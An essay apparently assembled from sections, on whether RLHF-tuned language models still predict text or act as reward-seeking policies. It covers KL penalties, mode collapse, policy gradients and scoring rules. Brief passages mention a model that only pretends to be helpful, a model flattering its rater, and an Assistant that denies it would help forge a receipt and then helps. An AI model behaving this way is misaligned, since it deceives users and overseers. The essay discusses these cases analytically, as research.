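Training on text minimises KL(data ‖ model), whereas penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π*), with the average taken over the model's own answers. Researchers call these the forward and reverse directions, and they punish different mistakes. Suppose that a target distribution contains two good answers and a small chance of a bad one, and that a network can only represent one of two imperfect alternatives:

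| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The broad model scores better in the forward direction because the narrow one almost never gives answer B, while the narrow model scores better in the reverse direction because it rarely writes anything bad. Reinforcement learning can therefore favour mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving a few answers where many would be acceptable. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to the reverse direction.

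Both divergences are zero at the target, however, so a network that could represent π* and was trained perfectly would reach it in either case. The direction matters when the network does not reach the target. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for his five-answer problem. One gives valid answers 93% of the time, in the right proportions. The other gives valid answers 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Their KL divergences from the base model are about 0.44 and 1.22, so their scores are 0.93 − 0.44β and 0.98 − 1.22β. When β is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher, even though it is much further from the conditional distribution. Lowering β therefore moves the target closer to the conditional distribution but can move an imperfect network further from it.

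Lambert argues that the reverse direction lets a model move towards high-reward answers while leaving its other knowledge largely unchanged, whereas the forward direction can take probability away from what the model already knew to cover the new examples. If so, a model could lose variety in its answers and still keep much of the base model's knowledge.

RLHF trains the reward model in the forward direction, on people's choices, and then trains the policy in the reverse direction against the reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that under ideal conditions the two steps together give the policy that best fits those choices. The conditions include perfect training and a reward model that can express exactly the same preferences as the policy. A tuned model would then be, in part, a predictor of which answer people prefer.

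Experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model that summarised posts did not match the ideal case. When the model was trained by direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of comparisons, GPT-4o rated its summaries above human ones 49.7% of the time. When the model instead trained on its own fresh summaries, ranked by a reward model, the figure was 56.1%. Both versions started from the same model and used the same human data, so the proof leaves out something that matters in practice.

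### Collapse at the optimum

Hubinger and co-authors treated mode collapse as a way in which real models depart from Korbak's formula. Later theory makes this doubtful. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with common settings the best policy is itself collapsed. Under the formula, the ratio between two answers is

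π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β].

Small differences in reward therefore become very large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, scoring 0.01 higher than another answer multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other by about 22,000. A network that matched this target perfectly would give answers with almost no variety, and a better algorithm or a larger network would not add any.

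If two answers have the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. For example, if the base model wrote one correct solution a hundred times less often than another with the same reward, that solution is still a hundred times rarer after training, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare answers so that the best policy gives all good answers equal weight. In their experiments, this increased variety without lowering quality. The reward then depends on an answer's rarity as well as its quality, so the result is harder to describe as text conditioned on approval.

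*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents collapse. It uses the same formula to show that the best policy gives some probability to every answer that had some under the starting model. The two papers differ mainly in what they count as collapse. In the three-answer example with β = 0.2, answer A has a probability of 0.0003, which is above zero, but a user would see it only about once in 3,700 replies. With β = 0.02, C would be more than a billion billion times as probable as B, so a user would almost certainly never see B, even though it is still possible.

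Other work supports a middle position. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and the KL penalty works against that pressure. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some variety but reduces accuracy on the training tasks.

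A lack of variety in a model's answers is poor evidence for or against the conditioning view, since a perfect update on very strong evidence would also produce it. A better test is to compare the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt that have equal rewards. A conditional predictor should keep the base model's ratio between them, so if training has greatly changed that ratio, the model is not the one in Korbak's formula.

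### What the base model did not contain

Conditioning can only reweight answers that the starting model might already give, so an answer with zero probability in that model has zero probability in the best policy too, however high its reward. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but an answer with a chance of one in a trillion will almost never come up in training, so in practice tuning can't reinforce it. If tuning teaches a model to do things that its base model could not do at all, it is hard to describe the tuned model as still predicting the kind of text the base model was trained on.

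The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had. *SAGE* cites a growing body of work in which training on checkable answers mostly strengthens solutions that the base model already favoured, and produces few new ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) finds that for models with 3 billion parameters, sharpening the base model's own distribution as it writes, without further training, can rival reinforcement learning on task rewards. Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may therefore only bring out existing abilities. But Marks and colleagues cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small models seemed to acquire the ability to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning can create abilities without starting from a predictor, as it did in game-playing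 programs like AlphaGo Zero.

Developers also scaled up later training considerably during 2025. Marks and colleagues did not find that their model of the Assistant became less useful that year, but they expect that the argument from existing abilities may weaken as the trend continues. They think developers would be more likely to lose the human-like Assistant if they trained models for tasks quite unlike conversation, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories.

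Marks and colleagues describe the strict conditioning view as "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". Tuned models contain some internal features that their base models lack, though in one study these were under 1% of the total. Many relate to refusals, false information or the format of a chat. The Assistant's preferences also seem to affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing, including the result of a coin flip in the user's message. Outside a chat, though, tuned models usually continue text much as base models do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may be leaking into the other characters. If so, the relaxed operating system view, in which all the goals belong to characters, could still be true, but the claim that training has left a pure predictor would not be.

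## The view that the model has become a policy and no longer predicts

The conditioning view treats reward as evidence about which text to expect. Others take it literally, as a reward for something the model did. In their view, reinforcement learning turns the network into a policy. Its probabilities then determine how often it takes each action and no longer estimate how often anything happens elsewhere.

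In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, describes its basic strategy as training models to take actions whose consequences people expect to like. He describes the aim in terms of acting well, without mentioning prediction by the model.

*A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates the difference with chess. Someone could collect chess positions, label each one a win or a loss by how the game ended, and train a network to predict the label. But a player also needs to know what move to make. Reinforcement learning is for problems like this, where a system has to choose actions over time.

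### One step of reinforcement learning

For a single prompt, a policy π has an expected reward of Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible answers y. To increase it, an algorithm needs to know how it changes with the network's parameters. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so the gradient of the expected reward is

Σ π(y) r(y) × gradient of log π(y).

This is an average over answers drawn from the model itself, so the software can estimate it by drawing a single answer, scoring it and changing the parameters by

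step size × r(y) × gradient of log π(y).

Any one step may go in the wrong direction, but on average the steps raise the expected reward. Researchers call each one a policy-gradient step. AlphaGo's second network was trained this way, with a win or a loss as the reward.

Suppose people are asked whether the window or the aisle is the better seat on a plane. 60% say "window" and 40% say "aisle", and a model trained on their answers gives the same probabilities. Each answer then receives a reward equal to its share of approval, 0.6 for "window" and 0.4 for "aisle". For simplicity, a single parameter θ controls the choice, with π(window) = σ(θ). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is then 0.4 for "window" and −0.6 for "aisle".

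Algorithms usually subtract an average score first, so that an answer becomes more probable only if it beats the average. Here the average is 0.52, which leaves 0.08 for "window" and −0.12 for "aisle". With a step size of 1, there are two possibilities:

- The model samples "window". θ rises by 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032, and the probability of "window" goes from 60% to 60.8%.
- The model samples "aisle". θ rises by −0.12 × −0.6 = 0.072, and the probability of "window" goes from 60% to 61.7%.

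"Window" becomes more probable in both cases, and on average its probability keeps rising until it reaches 1. The update uses the model's own answer, that answer's probability and a score, but no person's answer. The 60/40 split affects the update only through the scores.

Training on text, which raises the log-probability of whatever a person said, would have left the model unchanged. It would have pushed θ up by 0.4 in 60% of cases and down by 0.6 in the other 40%, so the average change would have been zero.

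Training a model on its own answers has an advantage over training it to imitate text. *GPT-2 preference learning* points out that an imitator has to copy bad text as well as good. An imitator may also have strange blind spots that its training does not target, because fixing them would not improve its predictions on a fixed collection of text. When a model learns by trial and error, its mistakes appear in its own answers and lower its score.

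In the basic method of reinforcement learning, the score for a whole answer changes the probability of every token in it, including the first. In an example from an online discussion, a base model starts a story with "Once" 10% of the time and with "Happy" 5% of the time. After "Once" it writes a competent, generic story, which scores well. After "Happy" it tries to write like Tolstoy and does it badly. Reinforcement learning makes "Once" more probable and "Happy" less probable, although human authors begin stories with "Happy" as often as before. The new probabilities depend on how well this model continues each opening.

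### What each objective favours when people disagree

The seat question also shows where the two kinds of training end up. This table gives the average log loss on people's answers and the expected reward for several policies:

| Probability of "window" | Average log loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.520 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.560 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.598 |
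| 1.00 | infinite | 0.600 |

If q is the probability that the model answers "window", log loss is lowest at q = 0.60, the true share. The expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This increases with q, so it is highest at q = 1, when the model always answers "window".

The same thing would happen if people split 51/49, because the line would be less steep but still highest at q = 1. Someone could work out the results of the poll from the best predictor's probabilities, but could learn only which answer was more popular from the best policy's.

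Korbak and colleagues note that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the algorithm explored every possible answer, the best policy would still always give the answer with the highest reward. They write that the plain objective treats the language model "as a policy, not as a generative model", and cite studies that found such collapse in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. They accept that someone who wants a translation may only need the best one, but a full distribution is still useful because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

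Raters also judge one answer at a time. *Epistemic calibration* gives the example of a person who prefers the more detailed of two images but would not want every image in the world to be as detailed as possible. Similarly, someone who likes the answer "window" might object to a chatbot that recommends the window seat to everyone. In principle, developers could ask people which whole training set they would prefer a model to learn from, but there are far too many possible sets.

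Raters could instead favour an answer such as "opinions differ, but about 60% of people prefer the window". The best policy would then give that answer every time. The split would still appear in the model's text, but no longer in its probabilities.

### "Goodness" instead of probability

In a 2023 comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a reader wrote that a base model's output is a probability distribution given the prompt, but a tuned model's output "no longer represents probabilities, but some 'goodness' relative to the fine-tuning". On this view, a token with a higher number is better by some standard, but not necessarily a more probable continuation. The reader allowed that ordinary next-token probability may also play a role.

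The reader also thought nobody knows what the standard is. Developers hope it is being helpful, honest and harmless, but the model may have learned something that only looks similar. A base model has trained on so much text that one can reasonably expect good predictions. Preference data are scarce by comparison, and they contain the raters' biases.

It is more accurate to call these numbers the probabilities of actions than their "goodness". They determine how often the software writes each token, and training has pushed them towards actions with high reward, but they aren't proportional to how good the answers are. In the seat example, the policy may give "window" 99 times the probability of "aisle" when the reward for "window" is only one and a half times as high.

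To show that two models can behave identically but differ internally, one participant in the same thread imagined a model trained by reinforcement learning and a second model trained on the first one's output until it matched almost perfectly. The example also complicates the word "predictor", because the second model has only ever learned to predict the first model's text. If both give "window" a probability of 0.99, that number is an accurate prediction in the second model and the result of a reward in the first. Nobody could tell which from the number alone, so the claim about "goodness" has to be about how the probabilities arose.

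### An agent in a world of text

A stronger version of the view holds that RLHF produces an agent. Steiner (2022) argued for it in the 13 December post of *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts on AI safety. According to Steiner, a base model is trained only to mimic its training data. The text may contain agents, such as characters with plans, but at every step the network only outputs a well-calibrated distribution. Steiner argued that RLHF divides text into good and bad and trains the network to always write the good kind, which produces "an agent that tries to steer the sequence in rewarding directions".

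*Take 13*, posted nine days later in the same series, describes this agent as moving through "the state-space of text" rather than the real world. Its actions are words, and it chooses them to lead the text onto paths it has learned to prefer. The post contrasts this with conditioning, which aims to have a model learn the distribution of possible human responses faithfully. It concedes that the two procedures can be very similar in practice, especially if developers use a model of human ratings to add to the conditioning data.

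If a model steers its text, this should be visible in how the text develops. Steiner gives the example of a text in which an invitation to a wedding party suddenly appears because it leads to a better score. A predictor would write the invitation only if the text so far made one likely.

One user reported that tuned models asked for a poem that does not rhyme would often begin as asked and then slip back into rhyme. An early base model would usually write the unrhymed poem, end it, and go on to something else, such as a blog post. The user's explanation was that RLHF rewards the whole answer, so a model can earn a higher reward by returning to a kind of text that reliably scores well. Next-token training never rewards a model for choosing a less likely token now to make the later text easier to predict.

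These observations are suggestive, but a predictor could behave in the same way if most of the chatbot poems it had seen rhymed. The same user expected newer base models to drift towards rhyme too, because their training text includes so many chatbot conversations. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* notes that later stages of training and better mixtures of data are also making base models more flexible. Comparing an old base model with a new chatbot therefore does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

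Marks and colleagues describe a coin flip in which the Assistant's preferences seemed to affect the result. This is harder to explain as prediction, because a good predictor would give heads and tails roughly equal chances unless the earlier text suggested otherwise.

### What a model is optimised for and what it is optimising

The commenter who wrote about "goodness" also claimed that people know what a base model optimises but not what a tuned model does. Another participant replied that this confuses what a model was optimised *for* with what it *is optimising*. People know exactly what both models were optimised for, which is log loss for the base model and an estimate of reward for the tuned one. They don't know what either model is optimising, if anything, and the participant asked how anyone would know.

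The distinction matters because training selects parameters by their results. A network that recommends the window seat 99% of the time might estimate what raters will like and choose accordingly, or it might just have a fixed habit of writing "window" after questions about seats. Both would earn the same reward on this question, but only the first would be choosing its answer to please raters. Similarly, a low log loss does not show that a base model is trying to predict anything.

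This is a good reply to Steiner's claim that the model "tries" to steer the text, but a much weaker one to the claim that the model is a policy, since a policy does not need aims. If reward has raised the probability of "window" from 60% to 99%, then 99% is not the share of people who prefer the window, whatever happens inside the network.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared models trained with different KL penalties. As the penalty shrank, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. This is a problem for the claim that models trained with a weak penalty predict text that people would approve of. It is less of a problem for the claim that they predict text the reward model would approve of.

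### The model as a warped predictor

A participant in the thread who agreed with the "goodness" comment still sometimes found it useful to think of a tuned model as a "warped predictor". This means comparing the tuned model with the base model's unbiased predictions and looking at how it deviates from them. Across all possible inputs, the deviation should contain everything agent-like that training has added, and it might be possible to extract the model's goals from it.

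In the ideal case, someone who had only the models from before and after training and the value of β could work out how much more the training rewarded "window". With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the best policy on the seat question gives "window" about 92% instead of 100%. On a log scale, the odds of "window" have risen by 2.0 from their starting point of 60 to 40. Multiplying by β gives 0.2, which is exactly the difference between the two rewards.

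The result is the reward that would explain the change, but some reward would explain any change, so it is not necessarily a goal the model has. Real training also falls short of the ideal, so some of the deviation will be accidental. The participant had no concrete proposal and was not very optimistic that the idea would add much to other ways of studying networks.

"Warped predictor" is a convenient description when training with human feedback has changed the model only slightly. A model that matches its base model on nearly all text, and differs only in declining to insult people, is easiest to describe as the base model with a correction. If the training has changed most of what the model writes, describing what the training rewarded may take fewer words.

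### The penalty, and the line between predicting and acting

The KL penalty also counts directly against the argument from collapse, because it changes the optimum so that "aisle" keeps 8% of the probability on the seat question. Korbak and colleagues show that the penalised objective is still an ordinary expected reward if the penalty counts as part of each answer's score. This reward is unusual because it depends on the model's own probabilities. How often a player chooses a chess move doesn't affect whether it wins, but here an answer's reward rises as the model makes that answer less probable. At 92% and 8%, the two answers receive the same reward, about 0.558, so shifting probability between them would not increase the expected reward.

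Korbak and colleagues take this as a reason to stop thinking of the model as a policy. They contrast the usual framework of reinforcement learning, in which the agent is "a decision rule represented as a probability distribution out of convenience", with frameworks that treat an agent as a generative model. They show that the best penalised model need not always give one answer. But 92% is still higher than 60%, so the penalty alone does not make the model's probabilities match what people say.

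Under some theories, there is also no sharp line between predicting and acting. Korbak and colleagues draw on "control as inference", which formalises decisions as a kind of probabilistic inference. Steiner takes a similar point from perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. In everyday speech, too, a statement such as "I'll be at the station at six" is both a prediction and a decision.

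Steiner grants that, from some perspective, a tuned model just has strange beliefs that it has updated too far. But Steiner cares about which description is more useful, and "agent" seems much more useful. This position is reasonable but weaker than the claim that the model no longer predicts. If both descriptions are available, someone with a different use in mind could prefer "predictor" without making a mistake.

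### Where the case is strongest and weakest

The policy view fits best after long reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In this training, the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion or writing, and some methods leave out the KL penalty.

The bit-counting experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues show how far such training can move a model. After training on text, their network showed its working in a quarter of its answers. Those answers were nearly always right, and the rest were guesses. In one of the algorithms they tested, the network generates answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with the usual log loss. Among the correct answers, the share with working is

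0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.40.

If the network matches this share perfectly and repeats the procedure, the odds of a long answer double in each round. The share rises from 25% to 40%, then 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%. Even if only one example in a thousand had included working, about ten rounds would raise the share to half.

Since every round uses the usual log loss, one could say that the network always predicts something, namely the correct answers of its own previous version. But its target moves as soon as the network reaches it, and after a few rounds there is no independent body of text in which 91% of the answers include working. The network has become better at the task and worse at predicting the examples it started from. (In another sense it has become a better predictor, because it now gets the number of ones right. Tsilivis and colleagues themselves describe the task as predicting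 whether that number is odd or even.)

This view is weakest for models trained only on example answers. If 60% of the people who write the examples choose "window", log loss is lowest when the model chooses it 60% of the time. The training has changed whose text the model predicts, and Tsilivis and colleagues count this stage as part of next-token prediction. The "goodness" comment overextends its claim by including such models. Developers can, however, make the model a worse predictor by training for too many passes over the examples, as with InstructGPT.

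It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour which kind of training it has had. Christiano thought imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes at the time, and that people overestimate how much RLHF changes behaviour compared with the alternatives. A commenter on the post attributed almost all the differences critics had noticed to training on examples.

Two OpenAI models show how small the difference between reinforcement learning and imitation can be. According to comments under the same post, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and trained its predecessor, text-davinci-002, to imitate the model outputs that reviewers had rated highest. Some people would call the method used for text-davinci-002 RLHF, and others reserve the term for training against a reward model. People noticed that text-davinci-002 gave unusually uniform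 answers and at first blamed RLHF.

Imitating highly rated outputs is much like a single round of discarding and retraining. On the seat question, if reviewers kept 60% of the "window" answers and 40% of the "aisle" answers, one round would move a model from 60% "window" to 69%, a second would move it to 77%, and after ten it would be at about 99%. A model trained only on what people wrote stays at 60%. By the tenth round, the model would predict people's answers very poorly, though there is no particular round at which it stops being a predictor of them.

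## Whether a prediction needs something to be right or wrong about

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, tomorrow's weather will help to show how good the forecast was. If a user asks a chatbot for a poem about autumn, there is no existing poem that the chatbot was supposed to match. This suggests a short argument against calling a tuned model a predictor:

1. A prediction is something that people can check against an outcome.
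2. There is no outcome to check a tuned model's answer against.
3. So a tuned model's answer is not a prediction.

The first premise is close to the ordinary meaning of "prediction", and statisticians and philosophers have each made it more precise. The second is harder to defend, because a tuned model might be predicting any of at least five things.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get the lowest average penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. Log loss is proper, which is why it pulls a model's probability for "mat" towards 70% when "mat" comes next 70% of the time. Another proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome,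 with the outcome counting as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster says q, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can only affect (q − p)², which is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 90%, and 0.30 for 100%.

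Some scoring rules use outcomes but are not proper. Suppose a forecaster who gives rain a probability of q earns q pounds if it rains and 1 − q pounds if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is 70%, the average payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, so the forecaster earns most by always saying that rain is certain. The expected reward on the aeroplane seat question, 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), has the same form. Reinforcement learning without a penalty can therefore use facts about what people prefer and still move a model's probabilities away from those facts.

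Scoring rules capture the first premise because they need an outcome to produce a score. But they don't determine which probabilities are predictions. For example, anyone can compute a tuned model's log loss on a biography of Thomas Jefferson, whether or not it makes sense to say that the model was predicting the biography.

### Whose mistake it is

In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may end up with the same words on them. But if the list says "butter" and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective's record says "butter", the mistake is in the record, and changing the word will correct it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because the record is supposed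 to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit the list. A prediction, like the record, is supposed to fit the world.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly distinguishes belief from imagining. Both represent things, but only belief has truth as its standard of correctness. A false belief that gives someone more confidence in the kitchen may be good to have, but it is still defective as a belief.

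In training on text, the document is like the man's shopping and the model's probabilities are like the detective's record. When they disagree, the algorithm corrects the probabilities. In RLHF, the reward model is more like the shopping list, because it specifies what the developers want. The tuned model's answer is like what the man puts in his basket, rather than a list or a record, and a low score is like his having bought the wrong thing.

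Direction of fit therefore adds a condition to the first premise. A tuned model is predicting something only if there is a fact about that thing and a mismatch with that fact counts as the model's error.

### What a person would have written

A researcher could give the user's prompt to a human writer and compute the model's log loss on the writer's answer. OpenAI collected such answers for InstructGPT. So there can be an outcome to score the model against, and it is usually missing only because nobody has asked a person to write it.

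If a model predicts what a person would write, it is hard to say which person. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out that human behaviour isn't well defined without an environment, and that what people write depends strongly on theirs. A published poet, a contractor with a style guide and a teenager on a forum would write different poems about autumn. Hubinger and colleagues call the whole process that turns the world into training data a model's "camera". A base model's camera includes everything from people posting on the internet to the software that collects, filters and tokenises the posts. If the data instead comes from 40 contractors following a company's instructions, the camera is narrower but equally definite. Once the camera is specified, there is a fact about what it would record, even if nobody knows it.

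A model trained only on example answers also meets the condition about error. If the contractors choose "window" 60% of the time and the model chooses it 99% of the time, the model's log loss is needlessly high, and further training would correct the mismatch. After reinforcement learning, the same mismatch may not count as an error, because developers who are happy with the answers have no reason to lower the 99%.

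### What the raters chose

The raters' choices are facts too, and developers have records of them, but raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues collected agreement rates from several projects. Pairs of raters agreed on 68% of comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and nearly 73% in the InstructGPT work. Raters agreed with the researchers running the project 77% of the time in the summarisation work, but only 63% in another study.

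If every pair of answers divided the raters in the same way, 68% agreement would mean an 80/20 split, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and 72% agreement would mean roughly 83/17. Someone who always knew the majority's view would then still be wrong about a randomly chosen rater in about one case in five or six.

Korbak and colleagues write that this diversity makes the notion of a ground truth for the reward model problematic. That is correct if a ground truth has to be a single right ranking. But if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, that percentage is a fact that a reward model can predict correctly.

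Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters' judgements can have. They can extend the designers' own judgements about what the outputs should be, provide independent evidence about some fact, or carry an authority of their own. A judgement used as evidence can be mistaken, like the detective's record, as when a rater prefers the answer with the wrong date. When raters exercise their own authority, their judgement is more like the shopping list, and a rater who prefers the shorter poem has not made a mistake. A reward model can predict both kinds of judgement.

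It doesn't follow that the language model trained against the reward model predicts the judgement too. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards is log (0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Suppose also that the base model gives the two answers equal probability. The best policy under a KL penalty then gives A odds of exp(0.405/β) to 1:

| β | Odds of A | Probability of A |
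|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With β = 1, the tuned model's probability of A equals the share of raters who prefer A, so the model predicts the raters. With β = 0.1, the model no longer predicts them, although the raters, reward model and base model are unchanged. If 80% of raters preferred A to B, the model at this β would be about a million times as likely to produce A as B.

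Even at β = 1, the match depends on the base model giving both answers equal probability. If the base model already gave A 60%, the same training would raise that to 69%. For a tuned model to predict its raters this way, developers would need a much stronger penalty than many of them use and a base model with no preference between the answers. With β = 0.1, the raters' 60% can be recovered only by comparing the tuned model with the base model, as with the "warped predictor".

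### Text that people would approve of

On the conditioning view, the tuned model predicts text from the base model's distribution, given that people approve of it. This prediction can also be right or wrong. If raters judged a large sample of the base model's answers, the tuned model's probability for "window" could be checked against the share of approved answers that contain "window".

Hubinger and colleagues discuss decision transformers, which train on this target directly. A decision transformer learns from outputs paired with the rewards they received, and it predicts the reward before it produces the output. To get a good answer, a user conditions on a high reward. The training can use ordinary supervised learning, so the loss rises when the model's probabilities don't match the outputs that earned a given reward. Such a model is a predictor of highly rated text in a full sense. But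 if a user asks for a reward well above any in the training data, there are no recorded outputs to check the result against.

With RLHF, it becomes unclear what the model should be predicting when it meets a new kind of prompt, because several conditions can fit the same reward. For example, the same reward can fit both a helpful AI and one that only pretends to be helpful. Hubinger and colleagues give another example, in which a model is rewarded for camera images that people find beautiful. If that model later produces a flattering portrait of the rater, the portrait is a wrong prediction if the condition was a more beautiful world, but a correct one if the condition was a flatterer who wants the rater's approval.

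They have a related worry about training on outputs that developers selected for high reward. They say no clear "camera" corresponds to such a data set, because the developers chose the examples for a reason other than how well they represent the world. This seems slightly too strong, since the selection is itself a procedure, and anyone who repeats it with the same model and raters will get more data of the same kind. But they are right that the procedure doesn't determine what the model should say in cases where nobody has applied it.

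### What the Assistant would say

According to the persona selection model, a tuned model predicts what the Assistant would say. That prediction can be wrong only if there are facts about the Assistant beyond what the model writes.

There are some facts about fictional characters that a prediction can get right or wrong. Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street because Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that he does, and if a new story had him living in Paris without explanation, readers could call it a mistake. But there is probably no fact about his blood type. The Assistant is similar. Its developers may have written a description of its character, the training examples show how it behaves, and the earlier turns of a conversation limit what it can consistently say next. If all of these make the Assistant polite and the model writes an insult, it is reasonable to say that the model got the character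 wrong. But none of them determines whether the Assistant would call a film "moving" or "touching", and many of a language model's choices are between words like these.

In those cases the Assistant says "moving" because the model writes "moving", so the output is self-fulfilling. That isn't always a problem for a prediction. Suppose a well-known analyst predicts that a bank will fail, and it fails because its customers panic and withdraw their money. The customers might have ignored the warning, so the prediction could have been wrong. But if a model gives "moving" a probability of 0.97 and the software samples from the model, the Assistant will say "moving" 97% of the time. If the model had given it 0.03, the Assistant would have said it 3% of the time, and the "prediction" would have been just as accurate.

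Some software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling. If the model gives "moving" a probability of 0.97, the Assistant then says "moving" every time, so 0.97 is slightly too low. How well the model predicts the Assistant would therefore depend on a sampling setting, which is odd if the model is supposed to be right about the Assistant's character.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a more serious version of this problem. In imitative amplification, people break a hard question into parts, answer them with the current model's help, and train the model to imitate the result. The model may end up predicting itself, and there can be several *fixed points*, meaning predictions that would come true if the model made them. On the choice between "moving" and "touching", every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues think that dividing up the questions carefully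 enough would in theory leave only one fixed point, but that in practice there could be more. Which one the training reached would then depend on how the early models made their predictions.

If a model's own samples are the outcomes it is scored on, it can get a perfect log loss by becoming completely predictable, without learning anything about the world. Its average loss is 0.67 when its samples split 60/40 between two options, 0.33 at 90/10 and zero at 100/0. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if models choose fixed points by how predictable they make the world, the result could be highly unsafe.

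A tuned model can be wrong about the Assistant in what it *writes*. If a user asks whether the Assistant would help to forge a receipt, the model may write "no" and then help with the forgery in the next conversation. The later conversation shows that the answer was false, taken as a claim about the Assistant, but not whether the model gave "no" the right probability.

### The correct answer

Some questions have correct answers that don't depend on the model, the raters or the Assistant. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris" is right. If a user asks who will win an election, the result will show whether the model's answer was right. That answer is a prediction in the ordinary sense, whatever sort of model wrote it.

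A prompt can also set the standard for what counts as correct. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 the names of a few colours with their red, green and blue values, then asked for the values of other colours. The model performed well. Its task was still to continue a text, but the examples in the prompt made some continuations correct and others incorrect.

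Training on checkable answers uses this standard directly. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is simply the probability that the model answers correctly. That is improper in the same way as the payment for the rain forecast. If the evidence available to the model makes one answer 70% likely to be right, the model earns most by giving that answer every time, and its probability for the answer then says little about how likely the answer is to be right. (Other rewards can ask a model to state its confidence.)

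*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) extends the idea of a correct answer to all requests. It describes RLHF methods as trying to "predict a good response" to a prompt, and formally defines a response as correct if its true reward is 1. By this definition, a good poem about autumn is a correct prediction. The paper also uses "policy" and "predictor" for the same thing when explaining that the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to its starting model.

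This definition is legitimate and gives the model something to get right. But a good poem is correct in the sense that it meets requirements, as a basket of shopping is correct when it contains what was on the list. Thousands of different poems could meet the same requirements, and a reader's liking one doesn't show that it was the poem that was going to occur.

### Prompts that nobody has written before

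A further problem with the argument from missing outcomes is that it applies to base models too. Suppose a researcher gives a base model the beginning of a letter of complaint from a lighthouse keeper to the moon. No such letter exists, so there is no next word for the model to be right or wrong about. If the lack of an outcome means a tuned model isn't predicting, the base model isn't predicting either when it continues the letter.

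Hubinger and colleagues describe the base model here as conditioning on the letter's tokens existing in the world. The researcher samples from a counterfactual world in which the letter made it into the training set. They add that this world is part of the model's own expectations about what would most likely have produced such a letter, not a real world that exists somewhere else. So the target is an idealised distribution, and "text that people would approve of" seems no worse as a target.

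Treating a model's probabilities as predictions of how often each token comes next is an idealisation even for text in the training data. A passage of several hundred tokens is nearly always unique, so the training data contains only one next token for it. If the model gives a token a probability of 70%, there is no frequency for that number to match. During training, the model's probabilities can at least be compared with the one real next token, but when the model writes new text, there is no real token to compare them with.

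A defender of the argument could accept the consequence and say that a base model predicts when it processes existing text and merely generates text the rest of the time. This position is consistent, but it gives up the usual reason for contrasting base models with chatbots, since people mostly use both to generate text.

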